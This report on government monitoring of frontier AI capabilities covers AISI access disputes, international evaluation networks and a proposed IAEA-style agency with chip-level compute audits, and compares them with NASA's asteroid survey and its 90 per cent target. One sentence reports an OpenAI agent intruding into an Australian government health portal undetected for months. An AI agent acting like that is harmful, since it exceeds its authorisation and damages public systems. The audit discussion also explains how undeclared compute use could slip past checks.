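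But the Act sets no benchmark score at which that duty begins, so the company would have to judge its own model. If it did not report a jump in capability, the Commission could designate the model only after somebody else noticed the jump, probably after release. The Act's duties would then apply to the model, but too late for an early warning.

The AI Office could narrow this gap by running a short, fixed set of tests on every new general-purpose model, whatever its training compute. It could test released models as an ordinary customer, without using its inspection powers. AIAL's count implies about 59 models, so one team spending a week on each would need a little over a year.

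## Monitoring across borders

The EU can demand access to a model that a company sells in Europe, but AISI has no such power, and most frontier developers are American or Chinese. A government without developers of its own depends on cooperation from abroad to detect capability jumps. In autumn 2026, a dispute over AISI's access showed that this cooperation can be fragile even between close allies.

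### The dispute over AISI's access

Doubts about AISI's access to models began soon after it was founded. In 2024 a House of Commons committee raised concerns about press reports that the institute could not test some models before release, although developers had agreed at Bletchley Park to allow such tests, according to Computer Weekly. Relations with Anthropic seemed better. When the company announced Mythos in April 2026 without releasing it to the public, AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. AISI published its findings six days after the announcement, The Star reports.

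The American order in June that cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was temporary. It came a few days after the models became available, according to Techzine's *Claude Fable 5 en Mythos 5 geblokkeerd* (2026). On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, for approved partners only. The Financial Times then reported that AISI had not received it. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing, and mentions British officials' fears of a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies.

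AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, said in a letter to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. He added that AISI talked to Anthropic and other companies daily and kept its "long-standing arrangements" to test major developers' models (quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*).

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Burnham was at the United Nations in New York that week, promoting AISI as a leader in AI safety. Two days after the releases, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

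On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon", a Google model. He said ministers had worked with the US government and developers to "retain" access, partly at a gathering King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland.

### What is confirmed

Some parts of this story have named sources, while others depend on people who would not be named.

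| Claim | On the record | In press reports |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic did not give AISI Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic's announcement limited the model to American organisations, and de Zoete's letter agrees | First reported by the Financial Times |
| The White House asked both companies to wait for an American review | No named person has confirmed it | Two unnamed sources told Politico, and an unnamed British official confirmed it to Bloomberg |
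| The request led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic has given no public reason | LBC's account, which draws on The Telegraph |
| AISI is testing new models | Narayan, who named only Gemini 4 Argon | Widely reported |
| The White House reversed its policy | Narayan credited talks with Washington but did not describe a reversal | The Telegraph and Bloomberg |

LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* links the request directly to Anthropic's decision. This is plausible because Anthropic wrote that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to widen access. But Anthropic had also restricted Mythos models for its own reasons, so the request may not have been the only cause.

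The restoration is less certain than the headlines suggested. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg report, presents the October announcement as a win for Burnham, but the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so a test of a Google model does not prove that either company had resumed sharing. The Indian Express notes that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. AISI has since published results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which is better evidence that it regained access to OpenAI's models.

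Outsiders cannot work out how many models AISI missed. In January 2026 a parliamentary question asked whether the institute had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. Narayan answered that the government gives no "running commentary" on the models it tests, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Confidentiality may help persuade companies to share, but it also hides the figures needed to calculate coverage, the proportion of models due for testing that AISI tested.

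### Why Washington wanted to go first

An unnamed American official gave Politico two reasons for making partners wait for the models. The developers are American companies, and the government wanted to secure American systems first. A model that is good at finding software flaws could expose weaknesses in government networks, so it makes sense to repair them before more people can use it. Each additional group with access also increases the risk of a leak.

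The official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". AISI had nevertheless tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release in early September. Both could be true if American officials had finished their review first, but nobody has published the dates.

The British government replied that AI risks "do not stop at national borders", in a statement carried by Business Standard. Britain can also make the American security argument, because it too has systems to protect. Narayan said in October that two government pilots using frontier AI had helped find and address more than a thousand vulnerabilities. While Britain waits for a model, it cannot use that model to search its own networks.

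A short delay would do limited damage to the record, because AISI could still add a late result to its catalogue with the correct release date. If an American review took 30 days, the maximum period of early government access under Trump's June order, and AISI then needed two to four weeks for its own tests, British results would arrive about six to eight weeks after the review began. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the cyber tasks that the best models can complete grow by about 16 per cent in 30 days.

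The damage to early warning could be much greater, because if the developer releases the model during the wait, AISI can't warn anyone before the public gets it. Longer delays make even the record less useful. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, waited three months for access to Mythos 5, according to Tweakers' *Europese cyberwaakhond kan Mythos 5 na maanden vertraging testen*. At the same doubling time, the length of those cyber tasks would have grown by more than half over those three months.

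Narayan acknowledged that Britain could not assume its access was permanent because it relied on "someone else's technology". The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) also warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release. A British law would not remove this dependence, since it could require a developer to provide access that the United States refuses to allow.

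### What the shared arrangements can observe

Governments began testing together before this dispute. When Britain founded AISI in 2023, it agreed to work with the American institute and with Singapore. By November 2024 this cooperation had become a network founded by Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China was not a founding member. In December 2025 the network took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

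The network's first joint test used Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. A later exercise compared models' safeguards in ten languages and found them slightly weaker, on average, outside English. An institute that tested only in English would have missed this. Such exercises also help members find out whether differences in set-up change their scores, which they need to know before combining results in one catalogue. But occasional tests of released models do not establish a trend, and membership does not entitle an institute to access another country's unreleased models.

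The International AI Safety Report has broader participation. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, leads more than 100 experts who review published evidence, and the British government provides the secretariat through AISI. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. In between, the team issued two shorter updates, the first of which covered new capabilities. These help because, if jumps occur at random through the year, an annual report would cover them after an average delay of six months, plus the time it takes to write. The team does not run its own programme of model tests, so it learns of most jumps after somebody else has measured them.

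The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a similar role. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, over American objections. The members assess existing research and report each year. Countries without a testing institute can learn from these reports, but the panel cannot require a company to hand over a model.

In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US government announced a separate arrangement with China, consisting of a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The incident channel could help if an AI agent from one country broke into systems in the other, but it would reveal a capability jump only after the new ability had caused trouble and somebody had noticed. For example, an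 OpenAI agent's intrusion into an Australian government health portal took months to detect and disclose, a security executive told Infosecurity Magazine.

| | What it can observe | Who pays | Who can block it | Does it see unreleased models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of institutes | Models that members agree to test | Each government funds its own institute | Members can stay out, and developers can refuse access | Some members do under their own agreements, but membership gives no right to them |
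| International AI Safety Report | Published evidence | Britain supports the secretariat | Britain could withdraw support | No right of access |
| UN scientific panel | Existing research | The UN supports it, but no budget for testing is known | The General Assembly could end it | No right of access |
| US–China channel | Incidents that either side reports | No separate budget known | Either government | No known provision |

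None of the four is known to have a numeric coverage target. They mostly help governments compare or interpret evidence, so they depend on national institutes and private trackers to collect it.

### How outsiders measure Chinese models

Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, so foreign testers can examine them without permission, as the American centre did with DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. The centre assessed Kimi K3 jointly with AISI, and the speed of that assessment suggests that two governments can agree on a result quickly when neither has to negotiate for access to the model.

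Open weights make past capability test results easier to check. Because nobody can recall every copy of an open-weight model, testers can run it again when they adopt a new benchmark or better scaffolding, and a sceptical government can repeat another government's test. Developers can withdraw closed models, as METR found when it tried to re-test older ones.

Foreign testers usually have to wait until a model is released. The Commons committee notes that open-weight models are difficult to control once released, and expects their low cost to speed their adoption worldwide. Testers also cannot see models that a Chinese company keeps for its own researchers. If a company stopped publishing the weights of its best models, foreign institutes could test them only as ordinary customers, and only if the company sold access.

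The existing assessments may therefore measure released Chinese models well but Chinese capability as a whole poorly. The American centre measured lags of six to eight months between released models, so a large unreleased advance on either side would change the true gap without changing the figures.

Officials in Beijing may not accept a record that only a rival country maintains, however carefully the American centre chooses its benchmarks.

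The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report with substantial Chinese participation, calls for coordinated evaluations that produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence", which suggests some interest in a common record. Zeng Yi of Beijing and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the report, and the contributors include staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent and Huawei. Its chart of capability gains draws on published scores, including figures from DeepSeek and Epoch AI, so it is not an independent set of measurements. The report excludes military uses and does not represent any government's position.

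The report assesses 24 countries' readiness to govern frontier AI, using public information up to 31 August 2026. At most seven of them (fewer than 30 per cent) had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The report also found clear gaps in the exchange of risk information across borders. Some governments may have secret arrangements that a survey of public information would miss, but these would not warn countries outside them.

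### An agency modelled on nuclear inspection

Some researchers want a permanent international body. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The agency would promote research, share AI's benefits, develop safeguards and check that countries followed them.

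Belfield would build the agency in stages. Governments would begin with the first frontier evaluations and develop the network of institutes, then agree on safeguards through international AI summits. The agency would then monitor compliance and finally try out audits and inspections of data centres. Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build.

The plan starts with national rules. Companies would notify their government before a frontier training run, and the largest data centres would give auditors anonymised reports on how much computing power they used. In one method, auditors would send a cryptographic challenge, a small calculation with a deadline, to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not respond in time may be busy with a training run that the company has not declared. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is calculating.

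Random checks can catch a company that secretly uses chips it has declared idle. Suppose it uses 10 per cent of them, and every busy chip misses the deadline for answering a challenge. If an auditor challenges 50 chips at random, the chance that none of them is busy is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 per cent. If the company uses only 1 per cent of the chips, that chance rises to about 61 per cent, and the auditor would need about 300 challenges to bring it down to 5 per cent. These calculations assume that the auditor knows where all the chips are, so they don't apply to chips in a hidden data centre, which the auditor could not check.

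Concentrated supply makes that assumption more reasonable. Belfield writes that only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in making advanced chips, while the nuclear goods under international export controls have between six and 59 manufacturers each. He proposes using this concentration as leverage, through a separate agreement that would let only countries that followed the agency's safeguards import state-of-the-art chips.

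This incentive would work better on countries that need to import chips than on those that can make them or control their supply. The United States has so much influence over the supply that other countries would struggle to use chips as leverage against it, and China could respond by making more of its own. Most frontier developers work in these two countries, so the agency might have most of its power over countries with little to monitor.

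Data centre inspections would also share the main weakness of the EU's compute threshold. They could identify large training runs for a monitoring programme, but someone would still have to test the finished models. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms reduced the need for computing power or if developers could spread training across many sites.

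British politicians have proposed less detailed versions. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, wrote to ask Burnham and the heads of the UN and the OECD for a treaty on the safe development of superintelligence, according to LBC. The Commons committee is collecting evidence on a global convention that Britain could pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027. Burnham wants agreement on his Manchester Compact that year but has acknowledged that the world can't wait until the leaders' summit in November, The Straits Times reports. Trump has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

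### Whether states would share the results

Governments may refuse to share the results an agency most needs. A rival can learn from a strong cyber result which model to steal, which attacks to expect, or how far behind it is. A weak result can reveal that a country's best model is less capable than others had feared. In 2026, Washington reportedly delayed a close ally's access, and the White House told the American centre to stop publishing assessments. China would have less reason than Britain to expect openness from Washington.

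Developers consented to the joint British and American tests of 2024, while the Kimi K3 assessment required no consent. Governments seem more willing to share a result when it reveals nothing they or their companies want to keep secret. An agency could therefore start more narrowly, with open-weight models, and ask every member to run the same tests. Disagreements over Chinese models would then be about the tests, which experts can examine, rather than about access to the models.

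For unreleased models, each government could test its own companies' products at home and report only a broad score and the date. It would not have to share the model or the details of an attack with other countries. A report that a model was six months ahead of the agreed trend, for example, would still let others prepare. It would also reveal who was ahead, so governments might agree to share the score but not the developer's name, although others could often guess the name because there are so few frontier developers.

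Other governments would also need a reason to believe the score. A country could understate a result by testing without good scaffolding, or not report it at all. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty eases a similar problem with sensors that can detect an explosion from far away, but no sensor can detect a new skill in a model on a company's private servers. An AI agency would need inspectors to watch the tests or repeat a random sample of them, and the country being inspected would have to let them in.

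## The asteroid survey and its 90 per cent target

Any country with a good enough telescope can search for asteroids without needing anyone's permission, and the United States pays for most of the search. Congress told NASA, the American space agency, to find 90 per cent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by the end of 2020. NASA missed the deadline and had found about 45 per cent by 2025. The survey is still the best-known public monitoring programme with a numeric coverage target.

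Near-Earth objects are asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them closer to the Sun than 1.3 times the Earth's distance from it. In 2013 an object 18 metres across exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia and injured more than 1,000 people. An object 140 metres across could devastate a region. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) estimates that such impacts happen about once every 11,000 years (9.1 × 10^-5 a year).

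### From one kilometre to 140 metres

An earlier goal was for NASA to find 90 per cent of objects at least one kilometre across, which could cause a global catastrophe. Accounts differ on when and how Congress set it. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA’s Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch* (2025) describes legislation in 1995 with a ten-year deadline. According to Astronomy (2025), Congress ordered the search in 1998, when astronomers knew of about 200 such asteroids, some 20 per cent of the total. Grav, Mainzer and colleagues (2023), in *The NEO Surveyor Near Earth Asteroid Known Object Model*, call this the "Spaceguard" goal and say astronomers reached it around 2010. That was about five years late if the ten years began in 1995, or about two if they began in 1998.

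The later target has a clearer legal basis. The U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs* reproduces the relevant part of the George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act of 2005. The Act requires NASA to run a programme to "detect, track, catalogue, and characterize" objects of 140 metres or more. It sets a goal of 90 per cent completion within 15 years, "based on statistically predicted populations". NASA must therefore run the survey, but its duty to reach 90 per cent is softer, with no penalty for missing the target. Congress accepted that completion would be measured against an estimated total, but did not specify whose estimate to use.

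NASA had to send Congress a report with options and a proposed budget in the first year, and another report in the fifth. In 2022 Congress added a report that NASA must send every year until the catalogue is 90 per cent complete, even though the deadline for reaching that target has passed.

The share of asteroids found can differ greatly from the share of impact risk they account for. Grav and colleagues cite an estimate that objects over one kilometre posed about 90 per cent of the total risk. By August 2025 NASA had found 874 of these and thought about 50 remained, so it had found about 95 per cent. If all objects over one kilometre posed equal risk, those 874 accounted for about 85 per cent of the total risk, though they make up only about 3 per cent of objects of 140 metres or more. Finding 90 per cent of objects of 140 metres or more would leave about 1 per cent of the risk from undetected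 asteroids, according to an expert team NASA cites. Finding an asteroid gives people time to prepare or to try to deflect it, but does not by itself prevent an impact.

### Progress towards the target

The most detailed public account of the survey's performance is the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), which shows that coverage nearly doubled in the decade before the audit. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) gives the numbers behind a slightly later coverage figure, and The Washington Times (2026) reports a rougher one from Kelly Fast, NASA's planetary defence officer.

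| Date | Share found, 140 m or more | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 2014 | 24% | NASA Office of Inspector General |
| April 2025 | 45% | NASA Office of Inspector General |
| May 2025 | 44% | SpacePolicyOnline, on a House hearing |
| August 2025 | 45% (11,373 found, about 14,000 left) | NASA |
| February 2026 | about 40% of roughly 25,000 | The Washington Times |

The last row does not mean that NASA lost any asteroids. *NASA Warns 15,000 Medium Near-Earth Asteroids Remain Untracked*, a summary by the aggregator Particle.news, gives NASA's tally in early 2026 as 11,493, which is 46 per cent of 25,000. Fast may have rounded, or used an estimate based on size rather than brightness.

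The number of known asteroids of all sizes has grown much faster. Astronomers found the 40,000th near-Earth asteroid in November 2025, according to the European Space Agency's *40 000 near-Earth asteroids discovered!* (2025). ESA's *Newsletter June 2026* (2026) puts the total at 41,799 by that month. But most new discoveries are too small to count towards the target, so growth in the total is a poor measure of the survey's progress. Grav and colleagues found that objects bright enough to be relevant made up more than half of discoveries in 2011 and less than a quarter in 2022. The inspector general reports that annual discoveries of objects of 140 metres or more fell from nearly 500 in 2014 to about 400 in 2024.

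According to NASA's August 2025 figures, the survey needs to find about 11,500 more objects to reach 90 per cent. At 400 a year, that would take almost 29 years. It would probably take longer, because the easiest objects to find are found first. Discoveries of the largest asteroids fell from 19 in 2011 to four in 2022, even though astronomers were finding more than three times as many asteroids overall.

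Astronomers can also lose track of an asteroid after cataloguing it. Grav and colleagues found in 2023 that almost half of the known near-Earth asteroids had been observed for less than seven days. The paper calls these objects "basically lost", because their orbits are too uncertain for astronomers to know where to look for them. The figure covers asteroids of every size, so it does not show how many of the larger ones are lost. But NASA's task under the Act is to track objects as well as detect them, and the percentage discovered does not measure tracking.

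### Counting asteroids that nobody has seen

Astronomers call a survey's coverage its "completeness", which is the number of objects in the catalogue divided by the estimated number that exist. *NEOMOD 2* (2023) calculates it for each range of brightness. The catalogue is easy to count, so the main difficulty is estimating how many objects exist.

One way to estimate it is to build a physical model of where asteroids come from and what a telescope can see. In *NEOMOD 3*, Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues (2024) started with simulations of the orbits asteroids should follow after escaping from eleven regions of the main belt between Mars and Jupiter, and added comets as a twelfth source. They then calculated how likely the Catalina Sky Survey, a group of telescopes in Arizona, was to detect an object on each kind of orbit and at each brightness.

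To do this, they placed large numbers of imaginary asteroids in the sky and checked which ones the survey would have caught. An object might never enter the telescope's view, or might be too faint, or might move so fast that its light smears across the image. Once the team knew the chance of detection, it could correct the survey's results:

estimated number = number detected / chance of detection

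If the survey had a 25 per cent chance of seeing a certain kind of asteroid and saw 100 of them, about 400 probably exist. In practice, a program adjusts 30 settings at once until the model's predictions match the survey's detections, which covered more than 15,000 objects between 2013 and 2022. *The Debiased Near-Earth Object Population from ATLAS Telescopes* (2024) applies this approach to a different group of telescopes, which helps check whether the estimate depends on one survey's quirks.

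The target adds a complication because it refers to size, while most telescopes measure brightness. A small, pale asteroid can look as bright as a large, dark one. Astronomers convert one into the other with the formula

diameter in km = (1329 / √albedo) × 10^(−0.2 × H)

where albedo is the share of sunlight the surface reflects and H is the absolute magnitude, a measure of brightness at a standard distance. Fainter objects have higher values of H. The usual assumption is an albedo of 0.14, which makes an object with an H of 22 about 140 metres across. But asteroids tend to be either much darker or slightly paler than that. With an albedo of 0.03, the same object would be about 305 metres across, and with an albedo of 0.17, about 128 metres.

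The conventional cut-off at an H of 22 therefore leaves out many dark asteroids large enough to count. Grav and colleagues used 23 instead, and estimated in 2023 that the catalogue was 38 per cent complete for objects over 140 metres. Nesvorný and colleagues combined Catalina's brightness data with infrared measurements of how reflective asteroids are, and estimated a total of 20,000, plus or minus 2,000. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* infers 22,800. The table shows how coverage changes with the estimated total if NASA's count stays at 11,373.

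| Estimated total, 140 m or more | Coverage | Still to find for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 18,000 (Nesvorný and colleagues, low end) | 63% | 4,800 |
| 20,000 (Nesvorný and colleagues, central estimate) | 57% | 6,600 |
| 22,800 (*Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*) | 50% | 9,100 |
| about 25,400 (NASA) | 45% | 11,500 |

NASA could gain 12 percentage points by adopting a different model of the asteroid population, without finding any more asteroids. None of these totals would put it at 90 per cent, so it missed the deadline whichever one is used. But an agency closer to its target could declare success by choosing a lower estimate of the total. A law could prevent this by naming an independent body to set the estimate and requiring the agency to recalculate old figures whenever the estimate changes.

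The number of objects found is also partly an estimate. Nesvorný and colleagues estimate that 830 objects over one kilometre exist, plus or minus 60, while NASA says it has already found 874. The figures agree within the margin, but taken literally they imply that 105 per cent of the objects have been found. The mismatch probably arises because astronomers infer sizes from brightness. Grav and colleagues describe a recalculation of brightness that removed about 100 objects from the group assumed to be over one kilometre.

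### Estimating coverage by re-detection

Astronomers can also estimate coverage without a model of where asteroids come from. They run a new survey, ignore the catalogue while searching, and check what share of the objects they found was already in it. If the new survey is a fair sample of all asteroids, that share should match the catalogue's coverage. *The near-Earth asteroid population from two decades of observations* (2016) describes earlier work that used this method.

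Suppose a new survey detects 500 objects, and the catalogue already contains 220 of them. The catalogue's estimated coverage is 220/500, or 44 per cent. If the catalogue has 11,000 entries, the total population is about 11,000/0.44, or 25,000. Chance could shift the coverage estimate by about four percentage points either way, which gives a range of roughly 22,700 to 27,800 objects. The method works without knowing the total in advance, which would also make it attractive for AI, where nobody has a complete list of models.

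The weakness is that this assumes a fair sample. Large, bright asteroids that often pass near Earth are easy for every telescope to see, so they are more likely to appear in both the catalogue and the new survey. This makes the catalogue look more complete than it is. Suppose 10,000 of the 25,000 asteroids are easy to see and 15,000 are hard.

| | Easy to see | Hard to see | All |
|---|---|---|---|
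| Existing asteroids | 10,000 | 15,000 | 25,000 |
| Already in the catalogue | 8,000 | 3,000 | 11,000 |
| True coverage | 80% | 20% | 44% |
| Seen by the new survey | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Seen and already catalogued | 320 | 20 | 340 |
| Estimated coverage | 80% | 20% | 68% |

The new survey gives an estimated coverage of 68 per cent, when the true figure is 44 per cent, and an estimated total of about 16,000 asteroids instead of 25,000. The coverage estimate is correct within each group but too high overall because easy-to-detect asteroids make up 40 per cent of the population but 80 per cent of those the new survey detected.

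Something similar happened in 2010, when NASA's WISE space telescope surveyed the sky in infrared. It detected 428 near-Earth objects during the main part of its mission, and astronomers already knew of 314 of them, or 73 per cent. Yet by 2014 NASA had found only 24 per cent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across. Both figures can be right, because WISE detected objects up to ten kilometres across, and astronomers had already found most of the biggest ones.

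Analysts can reduce the bias by sorting objects into groups and estimating each group separately, as in the last row of the table, but they then need enough re-detections in every group. According to Nesvorný and colleagues, the faintest asteroids, beyond an H of 26, have too few for the method to give a useful result. Harris and Chodas, whose population estimates many astronomers use, had to assume how the numbers continue beyond that point.

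Some orbits can also hide an asteroid from every survey for many years. If an asteroid takes almost exactly one or two years to go round the Sun, it returns to nearly the same position as seen from Earth, and may stay in the Sun's glare or too far away to detect. Such an asteroid is in neither list, so re-detection gives no sign that it exists.

The bias could also make estimated coverage too low. If a new telescope tends to detect asteroids that earlier ones missed, few of its detections will be in the catalogue. The best check is a survey that misses different asteroids from the earlier surveys but still detects most of the same ones. NASA's next telescope should come close, since Grav and colleagues expect it to detect about 77 per cent of the asteroids already in the catalogue.

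### A mandate without money

Congress set the 140-metre target in 2005 but authorised no extra money for it, according to Astronomy's *We still can’t protect Earth from potentially hazardous asteroids*. NASA had to pay for the search from a science budget that also covered missions to Mars and other planets. The inspector general concluded that NASA had never given the survey enough money to meet the 2020 deadline.

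Ground-based telescopes have found 97 per cent of the known objects of 140 metres or more, but they work only at night and in good weather, and they rely mostly on reflected light. NASA is building a space telescope, NEO Surveyor, that will detect the heat asteroids give off. Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter* explains that this works even for objects as dark as coal, and that the telescope can search closer to the Sun than ground-based ones can. NEO Surveyor should also measure sizes much more accurately, which would make it clearer which objects count towards the target.

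Grav and colleagues expect coverage to reach about 76 per cent after the telescope's planned five-year survey. NASA hopes to reach 90 per cent after 10 to 12 years of operation. If the telescope launches in late 2027 and starts work soon after, it would reach 90 per cent between about 2037 and 2040, at least 17 years after the deadline.

The project began as NEOCam, a proposal in a NASA programme for low-cost planetary missions. In 2019 planners expected it to cost no more than $600 million, according to SpaceNews (2023). The estimate and the launch date later changed, according to the inspector general's figures.

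| Date of estimate | Total cost | Planned launch |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | $896 million to $991 million | February to June 2026 |
| November 2022 | $1,595 million | No later than June 2028 |

Officials often round this to a rise from $1 billion to $1.6 billion. SpaceNews reported $1.2 billion for the November 2022 review, so its figure probably covers fewer costs.

Much of the delay came from annual budget decisions. In June 2022 NASA took back $33 million of the $143 million that Congress had provided for the telescope that year. For 2023 NASA had expected the project to need $174.2 million but requested only $39.9 million. Congress directed it to spend at least $90 million, which Lori Glaze, then head of NASA's planetary science division, said was not enough to restore the 2026 launch.

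Spreading the work over more years lowered the annual cost but raised the total, because teams and contracts had to continue for longer. Glaze told scientists that she would "take ownership" of the increase. The cuts of 2022 and 2023 account for only part of it, since the estimate had already risen well above $600 million by May 2021. The delay also left the survey relying on slower instruments for two more years.

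Because of later budget caps, NASA postponed work on the spacecraft to protect work on the riskier instrument, then had to renegotiate two contracts at an extra cost of $136 million. In March 2025 the project had no reserve left after allowing for known risks. It was still within its 2022 budget and schedule, and managers were aiming to launch in autumn 2027, several months early.

### What the inspector general found

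The June 2025 audit found that NASA had made real progress. The agency had set up a Planetary Defense Coordination Office in 2016, changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it in 2022, and written procedures for warning of an impact, which it lacked in 2014. But auditors found that the office had one full-time civil servant, helped by a contractor and several people who worked there part-time. A single executive had run the programme in 2014, when it was smaller, so its management had hardly grown.

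The auditors traced some of these problems to the office's place within NASA. Planetary defence provides a public service, but it competes for money with missions that answer scientific questions. Scientists had ranked it low in their surveys of research priorities until 2023. Two internal reviews that year called for changes, but neither led to any. NASA never released one of the reviews because officials expected senior managers to object.

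Equipment and staff were also ageing. NASA's survey instruments were more than 21 years old on average. One observatory needed to replace two cameras, and another expected many of its few staff to retire soon. NASA's main radar for studying asteroids was due to close for maintenance from 2026 to 2028. Yet NEO Surveyor and the new Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile could increase detections tenfold, and the new objects will be lost unless someone makes follow-up observations in time.

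The inspector general made six recommendations, including stable funding for NEO Surveyor, a long-range plan, and a better management structure. NASA agreed or partly agreed with all of them. NASA had no long-range plan for the years after NEO Surveyor's launch, and budget projections showed a significant fall in planetary defence funding after 2027.

### Whether the target failed

More than four years after the deadline, NASA had reached only half the coverage Congress wanted. It had come close to meeting the deadline for the earlier one-kilometre goal, when the population was about a thousand large objects, but the later goal required finding more than twenty times as many, most of them much fainter. Setting a target without a matching budget did not make the search fast enough.

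The target did help to get the telescope funded, though slowly. In 2020 the inspector general recommended that NASA seek money specifically to meet the 90 per cent requirement. NASA agreed, and later committed funding to NEO Surveyor. In 2022 it requested only $39.9 million for the telescope for the following year. That August, Congress ordered NASA to give the mission priority because of the missed target, and in December it provided more than twice what NASA had requested. The telescope's performance requirements also come from the 140-metre goal.

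The target gave auditors and legislators a number in law to hold NASA to. We cannot know whether public concern alone would have produced the telescope. In a 2023 poll, 60 per cent of Americans wanted NASA to make monitoring asteroids a top priority, while only 12 per cent said the same of sending people to the Moon. But NASA did not need the public's approval to give the money to other missions, and scientists had often valued planetary defence less than exploration. Even with the target, 17 years passed between the Act and NASA's commitment to build the telescope, so the target was at most a weak substitute for funding.

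Although NASA missed the 90 per cent target, its inspector general still cites it as an example of a good goal because it specifies a measure, a level and a date. The audit found that NASA had few or no ways to measure progress on four of its eight planetary defence goals. It gave as an example of a poor goal "increase NASA contributions to international cooperation", which NASA could claim to have met with almost any action.

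A precise target can also draw attention away from whatever it leaves out. The 18-metre Chelyabinsk asteroid and 2019 OK were both below the target's 140-metre threshold. 2019 OK was between 60 and 130 metres across, and astronomers discovered it on the day it passed inside the Moon's orbit. Congress later asked NASA to assess what it would need to extend the search below 140 metres, but did not set a percentage for those smaller objects.

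### The warning network and the 2024 alert

Observers send their measurements to the Minor Planet Center, at the Smithsonian Astrophysical Observatory in the United States. The center keeps the official catalogue for the International Astronomical Union. Its director told Congress in 2025 that it processes more than 50 million observations a year from 2,600 observatories in 80 countries. The center calculates and publishes each object's orbit. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory then uses an automated system called Sentry to check whether any known object could hit Earth.

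The International Asteroid Warning Network, which NASA coordinates, shares the results and organises further observations. Its more than 70 members come from about 30 countries and include space agencies, universities and individual astronomers. A separate forum of space agencies, the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, discusses how to deflect an asteroid on course to hit Earth. The United Nations has endorsed both groups.

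If an object larger than 10 metres has at least a 1 per cent chance of hitting Earth, NASA must notify the White House, Congress and other federal agencies. The International Asteroid Warning Network notifies the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs, which tells member states.

NASA used this procedure for the first time in early 2025. On 27 December 2024 a NASA-funded telescope in Chile had discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid that might hit Earth in December 2032. The risk passed 1 per cent in January and peaked at 3.1 per cent on 18 February, according to The Space Review's *An asteroid’s threatened impact may still impact planetary defense* (2025). New observations reduced it to almost nothing a few days later. ESA's *Newsletter January 2026* (2026) describes the case as the first of its kind in two decades.

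As measurements of an asteroid's path improve, the calculated risk of an impact normally rises before it disappears. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross somewhere along a line 1.27 million kilometres long, with every point equally likely. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so the chance of a hit is 1 per cent. If new observations shorten the line to 410,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.1 per cent. Once further observations exclude the Earth from the line, the chance falls to zero.

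The alert worked but exposed some weaknesses. Many of the officials who met to discuss it had been in their jobs for only a few weeks, and NASA had to explain what was happening. Astronomers estimated that the asteroid was between 40 and 90 metres across, too small to count towards NASA's target, so NASA could have met the target in full without finding it. ESA's *Newsletter April 2026* (2026) reports that, after the alarm ended, observations with the James Webb Space Telescope ruled out a possible collision with the Moon.

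Many countries contribute observations, but the United States pays for most of the system. NASA funds the Catalina Sky Survey and the two Pan-STARRS telescopes in Hawaii. According to Grav and colleagues, the two surveys made between 80 and 92 per cent of each year's discoveries over the previous decade. NASA also supports the Minor Planet Center and the calculation of orbits. The whole observation programme's budget was $41 million in 2025, which is small for a service that protects every country. In May of that year the White House proposed cutting NASA's science budget by 47 per cent. NEO Surveyor was still under construction in the autumn of 2026, but the proposal showed how much other countries depend on US funding decisions.

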